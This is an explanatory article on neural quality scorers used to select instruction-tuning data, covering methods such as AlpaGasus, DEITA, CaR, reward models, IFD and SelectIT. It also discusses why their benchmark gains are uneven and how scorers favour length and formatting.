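# Learned quality scores for choosing instruction-tuning data, and why their gains are uneven across benchmarks

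## What is a learned quality score, and why is it used to choose training data?

A learned quality score is a number, computed with a neural network, that rates a single training example. Developers of large language models use these scores in instruction tuning, the stage of training that turns a model that only continues text into one that answers requests. They usually have more examples than they want to train on, so they score them all and keep the highest-scoring ones. The results are often uneven. A model trained this way may write better chat answers than one trained on a random selection but solve fewer programming problems.

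### Instruction tuning

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining. Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, then trains the model further on instructions paired with good responses. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used pairs such as a request for an email inviting friends to a book club and a finished email with a subject line, a few sentences about the club and a question about the date of the first meeting. After training on enough such pairs, the model responds to new requests in the same way.

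The training signal comes from the response alone. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unleashing the Power of Data Tsunami*, a survey of selection methods, give the loss for one example as:

loss = − Σ log P(token *j* | all tokens before *j*), summed over the tokens of the response

Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss, which is small when the model assigns a high probability to each token of the response. The instruction serves as context, but the loss does not include its tokens. A one-letter answer therefore provides only a token or two to learn from, while a page-long answer provides hundreds.

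### The selection problem

The full collection of candidate pairs is the pool, and the number of pairs to keep is the budget. *Chasing Random* (Diddee and Ippolito, 2024) used four pools. The smallest, Dolly, has 15,000 pairs that Databricks employees wrote by hand, and the largest, Evol, has 196,000 that ChatGPT produced by rewriting simpler instructions. The paper's budgets went up to 10,000 pairs, which is still a common figure. For example, *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) chose 10,000 examples from public pools and tested the trained models on six benchmarks.

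Selection then needs a scorer, which gives each example *x* a number *q*(*x*). The scorer is a neural model or a quantity computed with one. Some scorers are language models prompted to grade examples (LLM raters), and others measure how well a model predicts the response. The usual selection rule is greedy. It sorts the pool by *q* and keeps examples from the top until the budget runs out. Qin and colleagues write this as choosing the subset with the largest total score. Because the total is a sum, each example's contribution depends only on its own score, even if it repeats other chosen examples. A variant draws examples at random, with probabilities proportional to their scores.

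### Why developers select

Large pools contain wrong answers and responses that do not fit their instructions, and training on them teaches the model to make the same mistakes. Pools also tend to hold many near-copies of easy requests and few examples of rare ones. According to Qin and colleagues, the benefits of selection include removing this noise, rebalancing the pool and speeding up training.

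Training on selected data may not save money, because scoring costs money too. Diddee and Ippolito estimate that training a 7-billion-parameter model on all 52,000 examples of Alpaca, a pool generated by an OpenAI model, costs $15.60 in rented computing time. Scoring the same pool cost $12.66 with AlpaGasus, a method in which GPT-3.5 grades each example, and $33.80 with the small scoring models of a method called DEITA. It cost $111.15 with a method based on Instruction-Following Difficulty (IFD), a score that compares a model's loss on a response with and without the instruction. For Evol, the largest pool, DEITA's scoring cost $130, while training on everything cost $216. Scorers differ widely in how much computation they need. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) lists two passes through a model per example for IFD and 2,000 for a scorer called NUGGETS. Selection saves money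 when the pool is large and the scorer is cheap, or when a developer can reuse one set of scores for many training runs. Otherwise, it is worth doing only if it produces better models.

That case draws heavily on LIMA, a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model that Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned on 1,000 examples in 2023. They took 750 examples from community websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves and drew 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 open-ended prompts with those of other assistants. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an earlier OpenAI model, in 65%. The same base model trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples did worse than LIMA. Zhou and colleagues explained these results with the "Superficial Alignment Hypothesis", which holds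 that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that tuning mostly teaches it which style and format to use.

LIMA used people, not a learned score, to choose and write its examples, and Zhou and colleagues named this effort as the main limitation of their approach. Automatic scorers such as AlpaGasus made it possible to choose examples at a scale that people could not. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) found that data chosen by a much simpler rule, taking the 1,000 examples with the longest responses, consistently beat the data from both LIMA and AlpaGasus.

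LIMA's success also depended on the kind of test. *LIMIT* (Jha, Havens and colleagues, 2023) trained two other base models on LIMA's 1,000 examples and compared them with models trained on more than 56,000 examples of shorter, trivia-like questions and answers. GPT-4 favoured the LIMA-trained models when it judged open-ended answers, but they did worse than the others on standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning.

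### The score and the thing it stands for

What a developer wants to know about an example is how much it will improve the trained model. For a base model *M*, a set *C* of other chosen examples and a test *T*, the effect of example *x* is a difference between two trained models:

effect of *x* = result on *T* after training *M* on *C* and *x* − result on *T* after training *M* on *C* alone

Measuring this for every example is impractical, because each measurement takes at least one extra training run. Testing every subset is also impractical, because the number of ways to pick 1,000 examples from 52,000 has more than 2,000 digits. Developers therefore use a quality score as a proxy for the effect they care about, because the score takes little compute. However, the effect depends on *M*, *C* and *T*, while a typical score depends only on the example and perhaps on one model.

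The usefulness of a training example depends partly on the base model. A model that already solves simple arithmetic problems gains little from training on them, even if the solutions are clear and correct. Qin and colleagues therefore separate the "quality" of an example, which they treat as intrinsic to it, from its "importance", which varies with the model's capability and the size of the selected set.

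LIMA gives good evidence that an example's value depends on the other examples in the set. When Zhou and colleagues trained a smaller model on increasing amounts of filtered Stack Exchange data, up to 16 times the starting amount, the quality of its answers stayed flat. Yet adding only 30 multi-turn dialogues to the original 1,000 single-turn examples raised the share of excellent replies in conversation from 45.2% to 76.1%. The test had only ten conversations per model, but the difference is large. The dialogues were valuable because the set had none, and a score computed from one example at a time cannot take that into account.

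The qualities that matter in training data depend on the task being tested, as *LIMIT* illustrates. Some recent systems try to make the scorer account for this. In *Agentic Instruction Data Selection* (2026), a language model writes a new grading scheme for each request, giving more weight to factual correctness for knowledge tasks and to logical rigour for reasoning tasks, then keeps the highest-scoring examples.

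Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, argue that "data quality" is underspecified. Under their definition, a metric tracks quality if examples that score higher on it produce a better model for the same amount of training. They sorted two data pools, Natural Instructions and FLAN, by each of four metrics, cut each sorted pool into three parts with roughly equal numbers of tokens, and trained a separate model on each part. One metric, alignment, uses a small neural network to measure how close a response is in meaning to its prompt. Alignment looked like a strong signal of useful data on Natural Instructions, but on FLAN the middle third by alignment produced a better model than the top third.

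The likely explanation is the length of the response relative to the prompt, which predicted useful data more consistently than the other metrics. In Natural Instructions, 48.7% of the examples with the highest ratio fell in the top third by alignment, whereas in FLAN 49.2% of them fell in the middle third. Once Necula and colleagues removed the high-ratio examples from FLAN, the middle third lost its advantage. Part of alignment's apparent predictive power therefore came from its association with this ratio, which was present in Natural Instructions but not in FLAN. The experiment used a single random seed, and the clearest differences were in how well the models predicted unseen responses, which is an imperfect guide to the answers they write. Necula and colleagues advise against using any single metric as a universal filter.

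### Judged and checked benchmarks

Researchers compare trained models on two kinds of benchmark. In a judged benchmark, the model writes open-ended answers, and another language model, the LLM judge, grades them. (An LLM rater, by contrast, grades training examples.) In a checked benchmark, a fixed rule or a run of the code determines whether the answer is right. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) argued for using LLM judges because people strongly preferred instruction-tuned assistants to their base models, while the two scored almost the same on benchmarks with short, checkable answers. They found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another.

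Three judged benchmarks recur in research on data selection:

- **AlpacaEval** has 805 single instructions. The judge compares each answer with one from a baseline model, which yields a win rate. Longer answers tended to win, so Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, added a version that estimates the win rate for answers of equal length.
- **MT-Bench** has 80 questions in eight categories, including writing, mathematics and coding. Each has a follow-up, such as rewriting a travel blog post so that every sentence starts with the letter A.
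- **WildBench** has 1,024 tasks from real conversations with chatbots, and the judge works through a checklist for each. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *WildBench*, built it partly because AlpacaEval is only 6% coding and 3% mathematics.

The checked benchmarks are more varied:

- **GSM8K** consists of grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of arithmetic. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, mark only the final answer.
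- **HumanEval** has 164 short programming tasks in Python. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, count a task as solved if the model's code passes a set of unit tests.
- **MMLU**, from Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Guessing earns 25%.
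- **BBH** (BIG-Bench Hard) covers 23 kinds of reasoning puzzle, such as evaluating logical expressions or closing brackets in the right order. Leading models had passed 90% by early 2025, according to Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025), in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, so it is now of use mainly for weaker models.
- **IFEval** has 541 prompts with requirements that a program can verify, for example a minimum number of words or output in a given format. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, defined 25 types of these.

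### Gains, and what an average can hide

Comparing a model trained on a scorer's picks with one trained on the whole pool doesn't by itself show whether the scorer helped, because it mixes the effect of choosing well with the effect of using less data. Jha and colleagues found that models trained on a few thousand random examples, or fewer, could do as well on standard benchmarks as models trained on a full set of more than 56,000. So if a model trained on a scorer's 1,000 picks matches one trained on the full pool, the scorer may have contributed nothing.

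A random baseline, which is a model trained on the same number of examples drawn at random from the same pool, avoids this problem. Diddee and Ippolito draw three such random subsets for each comparison, which shows how much results vary by chance. The gain on a benchmark is the result of the model trained on the selected set minus the random baseline's result. Even with equal numbers of examples, a scorer that favours long responses gives its model more tokens to learn from.

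Gains are uneven when they differ widely in size or in sign from one benchmark to another. The figures in this table are invented, and all are percentages:

| Benchmark | Random baseline | Selected data | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 20 | 29 | +9 |
| MMLU | 45 | 46 | +1 |
| GSM8K | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| HumanEval | 25 | 19 | −6 |
| **Average** | **30** | **31** | **+1** |

The selected data produced a much better chat model, but one that fails about ten more of HumanEval's 164 programming tasks. Both changes are hard to see in the average, which shows only a small improvement. The average also depends on which benchmarks are included, and without AlpacaEval it becomes a loss of 1.7 points.

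## How do the scorers arrive at a number?

None of the scorers below learned from the effects that examples have on a trained model, or from benchmark results. Their developers set them easier questions, such as what grade ChatGPT would give an example, which of two responses a person would prefer, or how well a model can predict the response. (Gradient-based methods, which estimate how training on an example would change the model, aim at the effect more directly.)

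### Language models as raters

The simplest way to score an example is to ask a capable language model for a grade. In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to rate the response in each of Alpaca's 52,002 examples from 0 to 5 for accuracy. The prompt could ask about other properties, such as helpfulness, but they considered accuracy closest to what people expect from a model. ChatGPT had to write the grade on the first line and an explanation below it. Because language models generate text in order, the explanation could not affect the grade.

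Chen and colleagues kept every example with a grade of at least 4.5, a cut-off they chose after looking at the distribution of grades. This left 9,229 examples, about 18% of the pool, and the model trained on them beat the original Alpaca model in GPT-4's comparisons. About 39,000 examples had a grade of at least 4.0, so more than half of the pool fell between 4.0 and 4.5. The grades are therefore a coarse way to rank examples, and a developer who wanted only 1,000 would probably have to break many ties by some other rule.

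ChatGPT graded accuracy by reading the response, with no reference answer or tool to check it against, so it could give a fluent mistake a good grade. Chen and colleagues noted that stronger models write eloquent but incorrect responses that even people find hard to catch.

A model's written grade can take only a few values, but the probability it assigns to a grade varies continuously. Sachdeva, Coleman and colleagues use such probabilities in Ask-LLM, a scorer for pretraining text described in *How to Train Data-Efficient LLMs* (2024). They show an instruction-tuned model a passage and ask whether it contains an informative signal for pretraining a language model. According to the prompt, an informative passage is well formatted, contains some usable knowledge of the world and has no harmful content. The model can answer yes or no, and the score is the probability it assigns to "yes", so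 two passages that would both get a "yes" can receive different scores, such as 0.93 and 0.71.

Ask-LLM has since been adapted to instruction data. OpenDataArena's *Model-based Scorers*, the documentation for a set of open scoring tools, describes a version that by default asks a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, "Is the following data high quality?" This question leaves out the definition of an informative passage, so the score depends on what the model associates with "quality". The tool reports the logarithm of the probability of "yes", so the score of −0.523 in the documentation's sample output means a probability of 59%. According to the documentation, scores above −2 are generally good, although −2 is a probability of only 14%. The score is useful for ranking examples, but it is not a literal estimate of the chance that an example is good.

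### Small models trained to imitate ratings

Grading a large pool with a commercial model is expensive, and the grades can be too similar to be useful. *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT often gave different examples similar scores. In one case, ChatGPT rewrote a request for a birthday wish for an animal lover into increasingly demanding versions. It scored the complexity of four of these 8, 8, 7 and 8 out of 10 when it rated them one at a time, but 1, 2, 4 and 6 when it rated them together.

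Liu and colleagues built the DEITA scorers on this observation. They made the complexity scorer as follows:

1. They drew 2,000 random examples from Alpaca.
2. ChatGPT rewrote each instruction five times in a row. Each rewrite added a constraint, asked for more depth, made a general idea specific or required more steps of reasoning. With the original, this gave six versions.
3. ChatGPT saw all six versions in one prompt and scored them from 1 to 5. It could give a 6 to an instruction that was too complex for it to answer.
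4. They fine-tuned a small LLaMA model to predict these scores from the instruction alone.

The quality scorer came from the same 2,000 examples, but this time ChatGPT rewrote the responses to make them more helpful, relevant, deep, creative and detailed. The scorer takes the instruction and the response together as input.

Both scorers learned ChatGPT's standard for improvement, because ChatGPT both wrote and graded the improved versions. One published example is a request for the title of a book about a political movement in the 1940s. The original response names a book in one sentence and scores 2. The version that scores 5 is more than four times as long, but it names no other book and leaves out part of the title. The complexity scale also depends on one model's abilities, since a 6 means that a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 rated the request as too hard for it.

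The finished scorers do not write out a grade. The code in hkust-nlp's *Model Card for Deita Quality Scorer* takes the probabilities that the scorer assigns to the digits 1 to 6, rescales them so that they add up to 1 and computes a weighted average:

*q* = 1 × *p*₁ + 2 × *p*₂ + 3 × *p*₃ + 4 × *p*₄ + 5 × *p*₅ + 6 × *p*₆

Suppose the scorer gives 5% to the digit 2, 15% to 3, 40% to 4, 30% to 5 and 10% to 6. The quality score is then 0.10 + 0.45 + 1.60 + 1.50 + 0.60 = 4.25. The average breaks ties, but it hides how sure the scorer was. An even split between 2 and 6 produces a 4, and so does complete confidence in 4. hkust-nlp's *Model Card for Deita Complexity Scorer* uses the same calculation for the complexity score *c*. (Both cards give a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA as the starting model, while the paper describes one with 7 billion.)

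DEITA then ranks examples by the product of their quality and complexity scores, *s* = *q* × *c*. Multiplying favours examples that do reasonably well on both, but it also lets a complex instruction make up for a weaker response. For example, a mediocre answer to a harder question (*q* = 3, *c* = 4) gets 12 and ranks above an excellent answer to a simple question (*q* = 5, *c* = 2), which gets 10. A separate step then skips examples too similar to ones already chosen.

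For dialogues, Liu and colleagues score the complexity of each turn separately and add up the scores. This gives long dialogues a large advantage. Four simple requests that score 2 each add up to 8, while a single request can score at most 6. Averaging over the turns would have avoided this. Summing matters for DEITA in particular, because more than half of its main pool came from two collections of chatbot conversations, ShareGPT and UltraChat.

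A scorer can also learn from people's edits. For *Clustering and Ranking* (CaR), Ge, Liu and colleagues (2024) started from 3,751 Alpaca examples that language experts had revised for fluency, accuracy and coherence, and kept the 2,541 whose text had clearly changed. They then trained a 550-million-parameter model to tell the experts' versions from the originals, which an OpenAI model had written. The model reads the instruction and response as one text and outputs a number, and training minimises its squared error.

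On held-out examples, the CaR scorer picked the experts' version 84.25% of the time, compared with 63.19% for GPT-4, 57.48% for GPT-3.5 and about 50% for guessing. The CaR scorer had an advantage here, because it had trained on revisions by the same experts and GPT-4 had not. Its lead over GPT-4 was smaller, at 78% to 65%, on a different test in which experts compared two models' responses to 80 questions. The CaR scorer is so small that scoring all of Alpaca cost only $0.02.

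The CaR scorer learned how an expert's revision differs from a typical Alpaca example, which may be of little help in a pool with other weaknesses. When Ge and colleagues applied it to a version of Alpaca with responses by GPT-4, models trained on the selected examples did worse than models trained on the whole pool. They suspect that the scorer could no longer tell good examples from better ones, although the smaller amount of data may also have contributed. Two large Qwen models used as raters had a similar limitation, giving a perfect score to more than 1,800 of 2,000 examples from this pool.

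Some scorers in OpenDataArena's collection learned to score from web text alone. The FineWeb-Edu classifier was trained on 450,000 Llama 3 ratings of web pages to predict how the model would rate a page's educational value. Another classifier learned from people's judgements of 22,828 web texts. To score instruction data, OpenDataArena's tools join the instruction and the response into one passage, which the classifiers treat as web text. Nothing in their training taught them to check whether a response does what its instruction asks.

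### Reward models

A reward model predicts which responses people will prefer. Developers usually build one to help train a chatbot by reinforcement learning, but it can also score training examples. Its training data consist of comparisons, in which a person, or a language model standing in for one, sees two responses to the same instruction and picks the better one. The usual loss for one comparison is:

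loss = − log σ(*r*(instruction, preferred response) − *r*(instruction, rejected response))

Here *r* is the reward, and the function σ turns the difference between the two rewards into a probability. If the preferred response's reward is 2 points higher, the model gives it an 88% chance of winning the comparison. Training lowers the loss by raising the preferred response's reward relative to the other's.

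Du, Zong and Zhang (2023), in *MoDS*, scored instruction data with a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project. It had learned from four sets of human feedback. They published scores for five examples from their data, including these three:

| Instruction | Response | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Define "economics" simply | A correct one-sentence definition | 6.44 |
| Put "The cat is drinking" into the plural | "The cats are drinking." | 2.62 |
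| Compute 2³ + 3² | 11 (the correct answer is 17) | −3.09 |

The wrong sum gets the lowest score of the three, though its score may reflect the bare number as well as the mistake. The other two responses are correct and complete, but their scores differ by almost 4 points.

A reward model's training loss depends only on the difference between its scores for two responses to the same instruction. If the model added 5 points to every response to a particular instruction, the difference and the loss would stay the same. Training therefore does not determine how the score for a good definition of a word should compare with the score for a correct plural. Data selection depends on such comparisons because the examples in a pool mostly have different instructions.

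The scale has no fixed zero either, so developers have to choose a cut-off for each pool. Du and colleagues kept examples scoring above 0 in Alpaca and above 1 in a mixed pool of 214,526 examples. They also used the reward model in a way that fits its training better. After fine-tuning a model on a small starting set, they had it answer the remaining good instructions and used the reward model to score its answers instead of the existing training responses. Low rewards pointed to instructions that the model still handled badly, and the researchers added some of these to the training set.

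Newer reward models are larger but work the same way. OpenDataArena offers one called Athene, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with an added layer that produces a single number. The tool shortens very long examples by cutting from the beginning, so the model may score a response without seeing the whole instruction. The collection also has a much smaller reward model trained only on preferences about harmlessness, and its scores match those preferences 74% of the time. A reward model's scores depend on which qualities people were comparing when they made the training data.

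### Scores from a model's own predictions

The remaining scorers need no grades or preferences. They use the probabilities that a language model assigns to text, which it learned in pretraining. The basic quantity is the cross-entropy loss, the same loss that instruction tuning reduces, averaged over the tokens of the response. Perplexity is another way to express it:

perplexity = *e*^(average loss per token)

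An average loss of 1.2 gives a perplexity of 3.3. The model is about as uncertain at each token as if it were choosing among 3.3 equally likely options.

Developers disagree about whether low or high perplexity indicates good data. In pretraining, filters commonly keep text with low perplexity, on the grounds that surprising text is often garbled. Sachdeva and colleagues found that these filters also keep unanswered questions and endless repetitions of common phrases. They can reject good text on unusual subjects, such as a detailed description of an art installation in Manchester. In instruction tuning, high perplexity can seem desirable because a model may learn something from a response it predicts badly. When Liu and colleagues tested perplexity as a measure of complexity for DEITA, many of the responses with the highest perplexity were very short.

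Perplexity mixes two kinds of difficulty. A response may be hard to predict because its wording is unusual, or because the model doesn't know how to carry out the instruction. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, designed Instruction-Following Difficulty (IFD) to isolate the second kind. They measure the loss on a response twice, once with the instruction in front of it and once without, and divide:

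IFD = loss(response given instruction) / loss(response alone)

Suppose a model's average loss on a response is 2.0 without the instruction and 1.2 with it. The IFD is 1.2 / 2.0 = 0.6, so the instruction reduces the loss by 40%. If the loss with the instruction were 1.9, the IFD would be 0.95, and the instruction would reduce the loss by only 5%.

Li and colleagues take a low IFD to mean that the model can already use the instruction well and has little to learn from the example. They take a high IFD to mean that the instruction is difficult for the model, so the example is worth training on. A score above 1 means that the instruction makes the response harder to predict, which they treat as a sign that the two do not match. They discard examples above 1 and select the highest-scoring of the rest, so an example at 0.99 is among the first chosen while one at 1.01 is excluded.

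A high IFD can have other causes, however. *How Instruction and Reasoning Data shape Post-Training* (2025) interprets a high value as a sign that the instruction is ambiguous or unhelpful. Both readings fit the formula, because a high ratio shows that the instruction did little to help the model predict the response, but not whether the problem lay with the model or the instruction.

Some developers use only the boundary at 1. *Quality over Quantity* (2026), a paper on training models to write the chip-design language Verilog, discards every example with an IFD of 1 or more and passes the rest to the next stage of selection. Used this way, IFD tests for mismatched pairs but doesn't favor instructions that are difficult for the model.

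The definition also varies. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* divides perplexities instead of losses. In the worked example, this gives 3.3 / 7.4 = 0.45 instead of 0.6. The two versions agree on which examples are above 1, but they can put the rest in a different order:

| Example | Loss with instruction | Loss alone | Ratio of losses | Ratio of perplexities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
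| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.74 |

The ratio of losses favours A, but the ratio of perplexities favours B. The first measures the share of the loss that the instruction removes, while the second depends on the absolute amount removed, which is 0.8 for A and 0.3 for B. Selecting by IFD may therefore yield different examples from the same pool, depending on which ratio a paper uses.

In the original method, Li and colleagues sort the instructions into 100 clusters by similarity, take ten examples from each and train the model once on these 1,000 examples. They then compute the IFD of every example in the pool, so that the scores reflect a model with some training in following instructions. They report that in a follow-up method, Superfiltering, a suitable prompt made this first step unnecessary, and weak and strong models gave consistent scores. Scoring with a weak model takes much less compute,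 and *How Instruction and Reasoning Data shape Post-Training* computes IFD with a small GPT-2 model. But Li and colleagues had presented IFD as a measure of difficulty for one specific model. If GPT-2 ranks examples much as a far stronger model does, the score must depend largely on the text itself.

*SelectIT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) combines a model's rating of an example with the model's uncertainty about that rating. It prompts the model to rate the example from 1 to 5 and takes the most likely digit as the base rating. It then multiplies the base rating by a confidence factor, which is the average gap between the probability of that digit and those of the other four. The factor is 1 if the model is certain and 0 if all five digits are equally likely.

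For instance, the model might give 70% to the digit 4, 20% to 5, and 5%, 3% and 2% to the others. The gaps between the top probability and the other four are 0.50, 0.65, 0.67 and 0.68, which average 0.625, so the score is 4 × 0.625 = 2.5. If the model instead gave 90% to the digit 3 and 5% each to 2 and 4, the average gap would be 0.875 and the score 2.6. The second example scores higher despite its lower rating because more of the probability is on a single digit. Liu, Liu and colleagues take confidence as a sign that a rating is reliable, but the formula lowers the score of an example with an uncertain rating, as if the example were worse.

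Two further steps make the score more stable. SelectIT repeats the rating with five differently worded prompts, averages the results and lowers the average if they vary a lot:

score for one model = mean / (1 + 0.2 × standard deviation)

It then combines the scores from three LLaMA-2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and weights each by its size, so the largest model gets 78% of the weight. The procedure requires 15 ratings per example, and the 70-billion-parameter model uses most of the compute.

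OpenDataArena also documents a scorer that tests a model's answers instead of its probabilities. The model attempts each mathematics problem four times by default, and the score is the share of attempts that fail. Unlike the other scorers, this one compares answers with a known solution. The score measures how hard the problem is for the model, but it does not measure how well the training response explains the solution.

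### What each scorer learns from and reads

These scores are based on different information, although researchers often use them as alternative measures of the same thing. *How Instruction and Reasoning Data shape Post-Training*, for example, splits data into high- and low-quality parts by IFD, by a reward model's score and by GPT-4o's rating of how difficult the instruction is. The difficulty rating is the same whether the response is right or wrong. A reward model may give a high score to an easy question if the answer is pleasant.

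The table shows these differences. The dollar amounts are for scoring all of Alpaca. The figures for AlpaGasus and CaR come from Ge and colleagues, and those for DEITA and IFD come from Diddee and Ippolito. A pass means running a model once on one example.

| Scorer | Training signal | What it reads | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpaGasus | None specific to scoring; the prompt asks ChatGPT about accuracy | Instruction and response | One ChatGPT call per example; $12.66 |
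| Ask-LLM | None specific to scoring; the prompt asks for a yes or no | The whole example as one text | One pass |
| DEITA quality | ChatGPT's scores for rewritten responses | Instruction and response | One pass per turn; $33.80 together with complexity |
| DEITA complexity | ChatGPT's scores for rewritten instructions | Instruction only | One pass per turn; included above |
| CaR | Experts' revisions of Alpaca examples | Instruction and response | One pass through a very small model; $0.02 |
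| Reward models | Human or AI preferences between two responses | Instruction and response | One pass |
| Perplexity | Predicting the next token | Response, usually after the instruction | One pass |
| IFD | Predicting the next token, sometimes with a short warm-up on instructions | Response with and without the instruction | Two passes, plus any warm-up; $111.15 |
| SelectIT | Predicting the next token; the prompt asks for a rating from 1 to 5 | Instruction and response | 15 passes across three models |

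## What do the scorers reward besides quality?

A scorer can learn to reward any feature that correlates with quality in its training data. For example, DEITA's quality scorer learned from responses that ChatGPT had rewritten to be deeper and more detailed, which usually makes a response longer, so it may have learned to score long responses higher. Scorers that use a formula also favor certain features because of how the formula calculates the score. Researchers have paid the most attention to length, but formatting and wording also affect scores, and an LLM rater's grades depend partly on how the developer writes the prompt.

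### Length

Small differences between formulas can change the length of the examples they select. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared several scorers on OpenHermes, a pool of more than a million examples from 16 sources. One scorer treated a high total cross-entropy as a sign of quality. This total is the usual loss, measured in bits and summed over the tokens instead of averaged. Every token adds to the sum, so long texts have an advantage. A 400-token response averaging 1 bit per token scores 400, while a 20-token response averaging 5 bits scores 100, although its tokens are much harder to predict. The paper found that this scorer favoured long responses but not any particular kind of instruction, so it selected simple instructions with long answers.

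Averaging over the tokens removes this advantage but gives one to short texts. The first few tokens of a text are usually the hardest to predict, because the model has little context for them, and in a short text they make up much of the average. IFD uses averages, and the instructions it selected from OpenHermes were only 42 tokens long on average. (Examples in the pool average 354 tokens, but that figure seems to include the responses.)

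Xia and colleagues attribute this result to the high perplexity of short texts. That is probably only part of the explanation, because IFD is a ratio of two values for the same response, and a short response tends to raise both. Short instructions are another likely cause, because they often give the model little information. "Write a story" leaves almost everything about the story unspecified, so the response is nearly as hard to predict with the instruction as without it. This puts the ratio close to 1, in the range that selection by IFD favors.

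The formula can also favour long responses. Fu, Hamman and Dutta (2025), in *T-SHIRT*, rewrite the perplexity version of IFD as:

IFD = exp(− average of Δ over the response tokens)

Here Δ is how much the instruction raises a token's log probability. Suppose an instruction raises it by 0.5 for each of the first ten tokens and has no effect after that. A 10-token response then has an IFD of 0.61, while a 200-token response has an IFD of 0.98, even though the total increase in log probability is the same.

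Real responses contain many tokens that the instruction hardly affects. In a version of Alpaca with responses by GPT-4, Fu and colleagues found that Δ was within 0.01 of zero for about 22% of response tokens with GPT-2 as the scorer, and for about 28% with two larger models. For instance, a model can predict "Einstein" after "Albert" whatever the instruction. Such tokens pull the IFD towards 1, so a response can score highly because much of it is predictable from its own earlier words.

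Scorers that learn from examples can acquire a length preference from the way their developers chose those examples. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, studied classifiers that filter pretraining data. The classifier learns to tell a trusted reference set from ordinary web text. An ideal one would score a text *x* as follows:

score(*x*) = P(*x* in the reference set) / (P(*x* in the reference set) + P(*x* in the web text))

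Any feature that is more common in the reference set than in the web pool raises the score, even if it has nothing to do with quality. When the reference set was OpenOrca, a collection of instructions with model-written answers, the classifier gave higher scores to short texts, because OpenOrca's texts are shorter than those in the web pool. Setting a minimum length for the OpenOrca texts did not remove this bias. It disappeared only when Nait Saada and colleagues drew shorter web texts to match. A classifier that used KnowledgePile as its reference set did not have the bias.

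The preference went away when the researchers changed the training data, which is good evidence that the data caused it. The CaR scorer learned from a similar contrast, between experts' revisions and the original examples, so any consistent difference in length between the two could also affect its scores.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *MIRA*, plotted the scores of four scorers against the length of each record. Their data came from mid-training, a stage between pretraining and instruction tuning, and consisted mostly of material for teaching a model to program. They sampled up to 1,000 records from each 10,000-token range of lengths:

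- **Perplexity** scores fell sharply as records got longer.
- **DSIR**, which measures how well a text matches a target collection, gave high scores to short records and very low ones to the longest.
- **DataMan**, a model that rates text on 14 criteria, varied less with length. However, it gave no score to records beyond its input limit, which include many logs of AI agents using tools.
- **MIRA**, their own scorer, changed smoothly with length and still worked on long records.

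Wang and colleagues conclude that perplexity and DSIR scores depend partly on record length. The plot can't show how much, because long records also tend to come from different sources than short ones. Agent logs, for example, may score badly because of their content rather than their length.

Some newer reward models favour short answers, despite reward models' reputation for favouring long ones. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on solutions to GSM8K problems. They had a Llama model attempt each problem 100 times, then picked a correct and an incorrect solution of similar length (171 and 184 words on average). They also had the Llama model expand the correct solution to an average of 477 words. If length had no effect, a reward model would prefer the original and expanded correct solutions to the incorrect one equally often.

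All five models failed this test. The oldest came from OpenAssistant, which also supplied the reward model for MoDS. It did no better than chance on the short solutions, but it usually preferred the correct solution when that was longer. Several newer models were less accurate when the correct solution was longer, and sometimes preferred a short wrong one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this can introduce the opposite bias.

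### Formatting and wording

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, measured how reward models respond to several surface features. They used RewardBench, in which each prompt has a better and a worse answer, and checked how often a model gave the better one a higher score. They then split the pairs by whether the better answer had more or less of each feature. The table shows the accuracy of FsfairX, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, and INF, which has 70 billion:

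| Feature | FsfairX, better answer has more | FsfairX, better answer has less | INF, better answer has more | INF, better answer has less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 95.1% | 77.9% | 96.7% | 95.7% |
| Paragraphs | 93.2% | 75.6% | 97.8% | 93.9% |
| Exclamation marks | 90.8% | 71.1% | 97.9% | 90.7% |
| Words shared with the prompt | 79.5% | 82.5% | 97.4% | 95.7% |

FsfairX was 17 points less accurate when the better answer was the shorter one, while the difference for INF was only 1 point. Both models did noticeably worse when the better answer had fewer exclamation marks. Shinoda and colleagues also tested bold text, but one side of that comparison probably contains only a handful of pairs, since every model scored either 66.67% or 100% on it.

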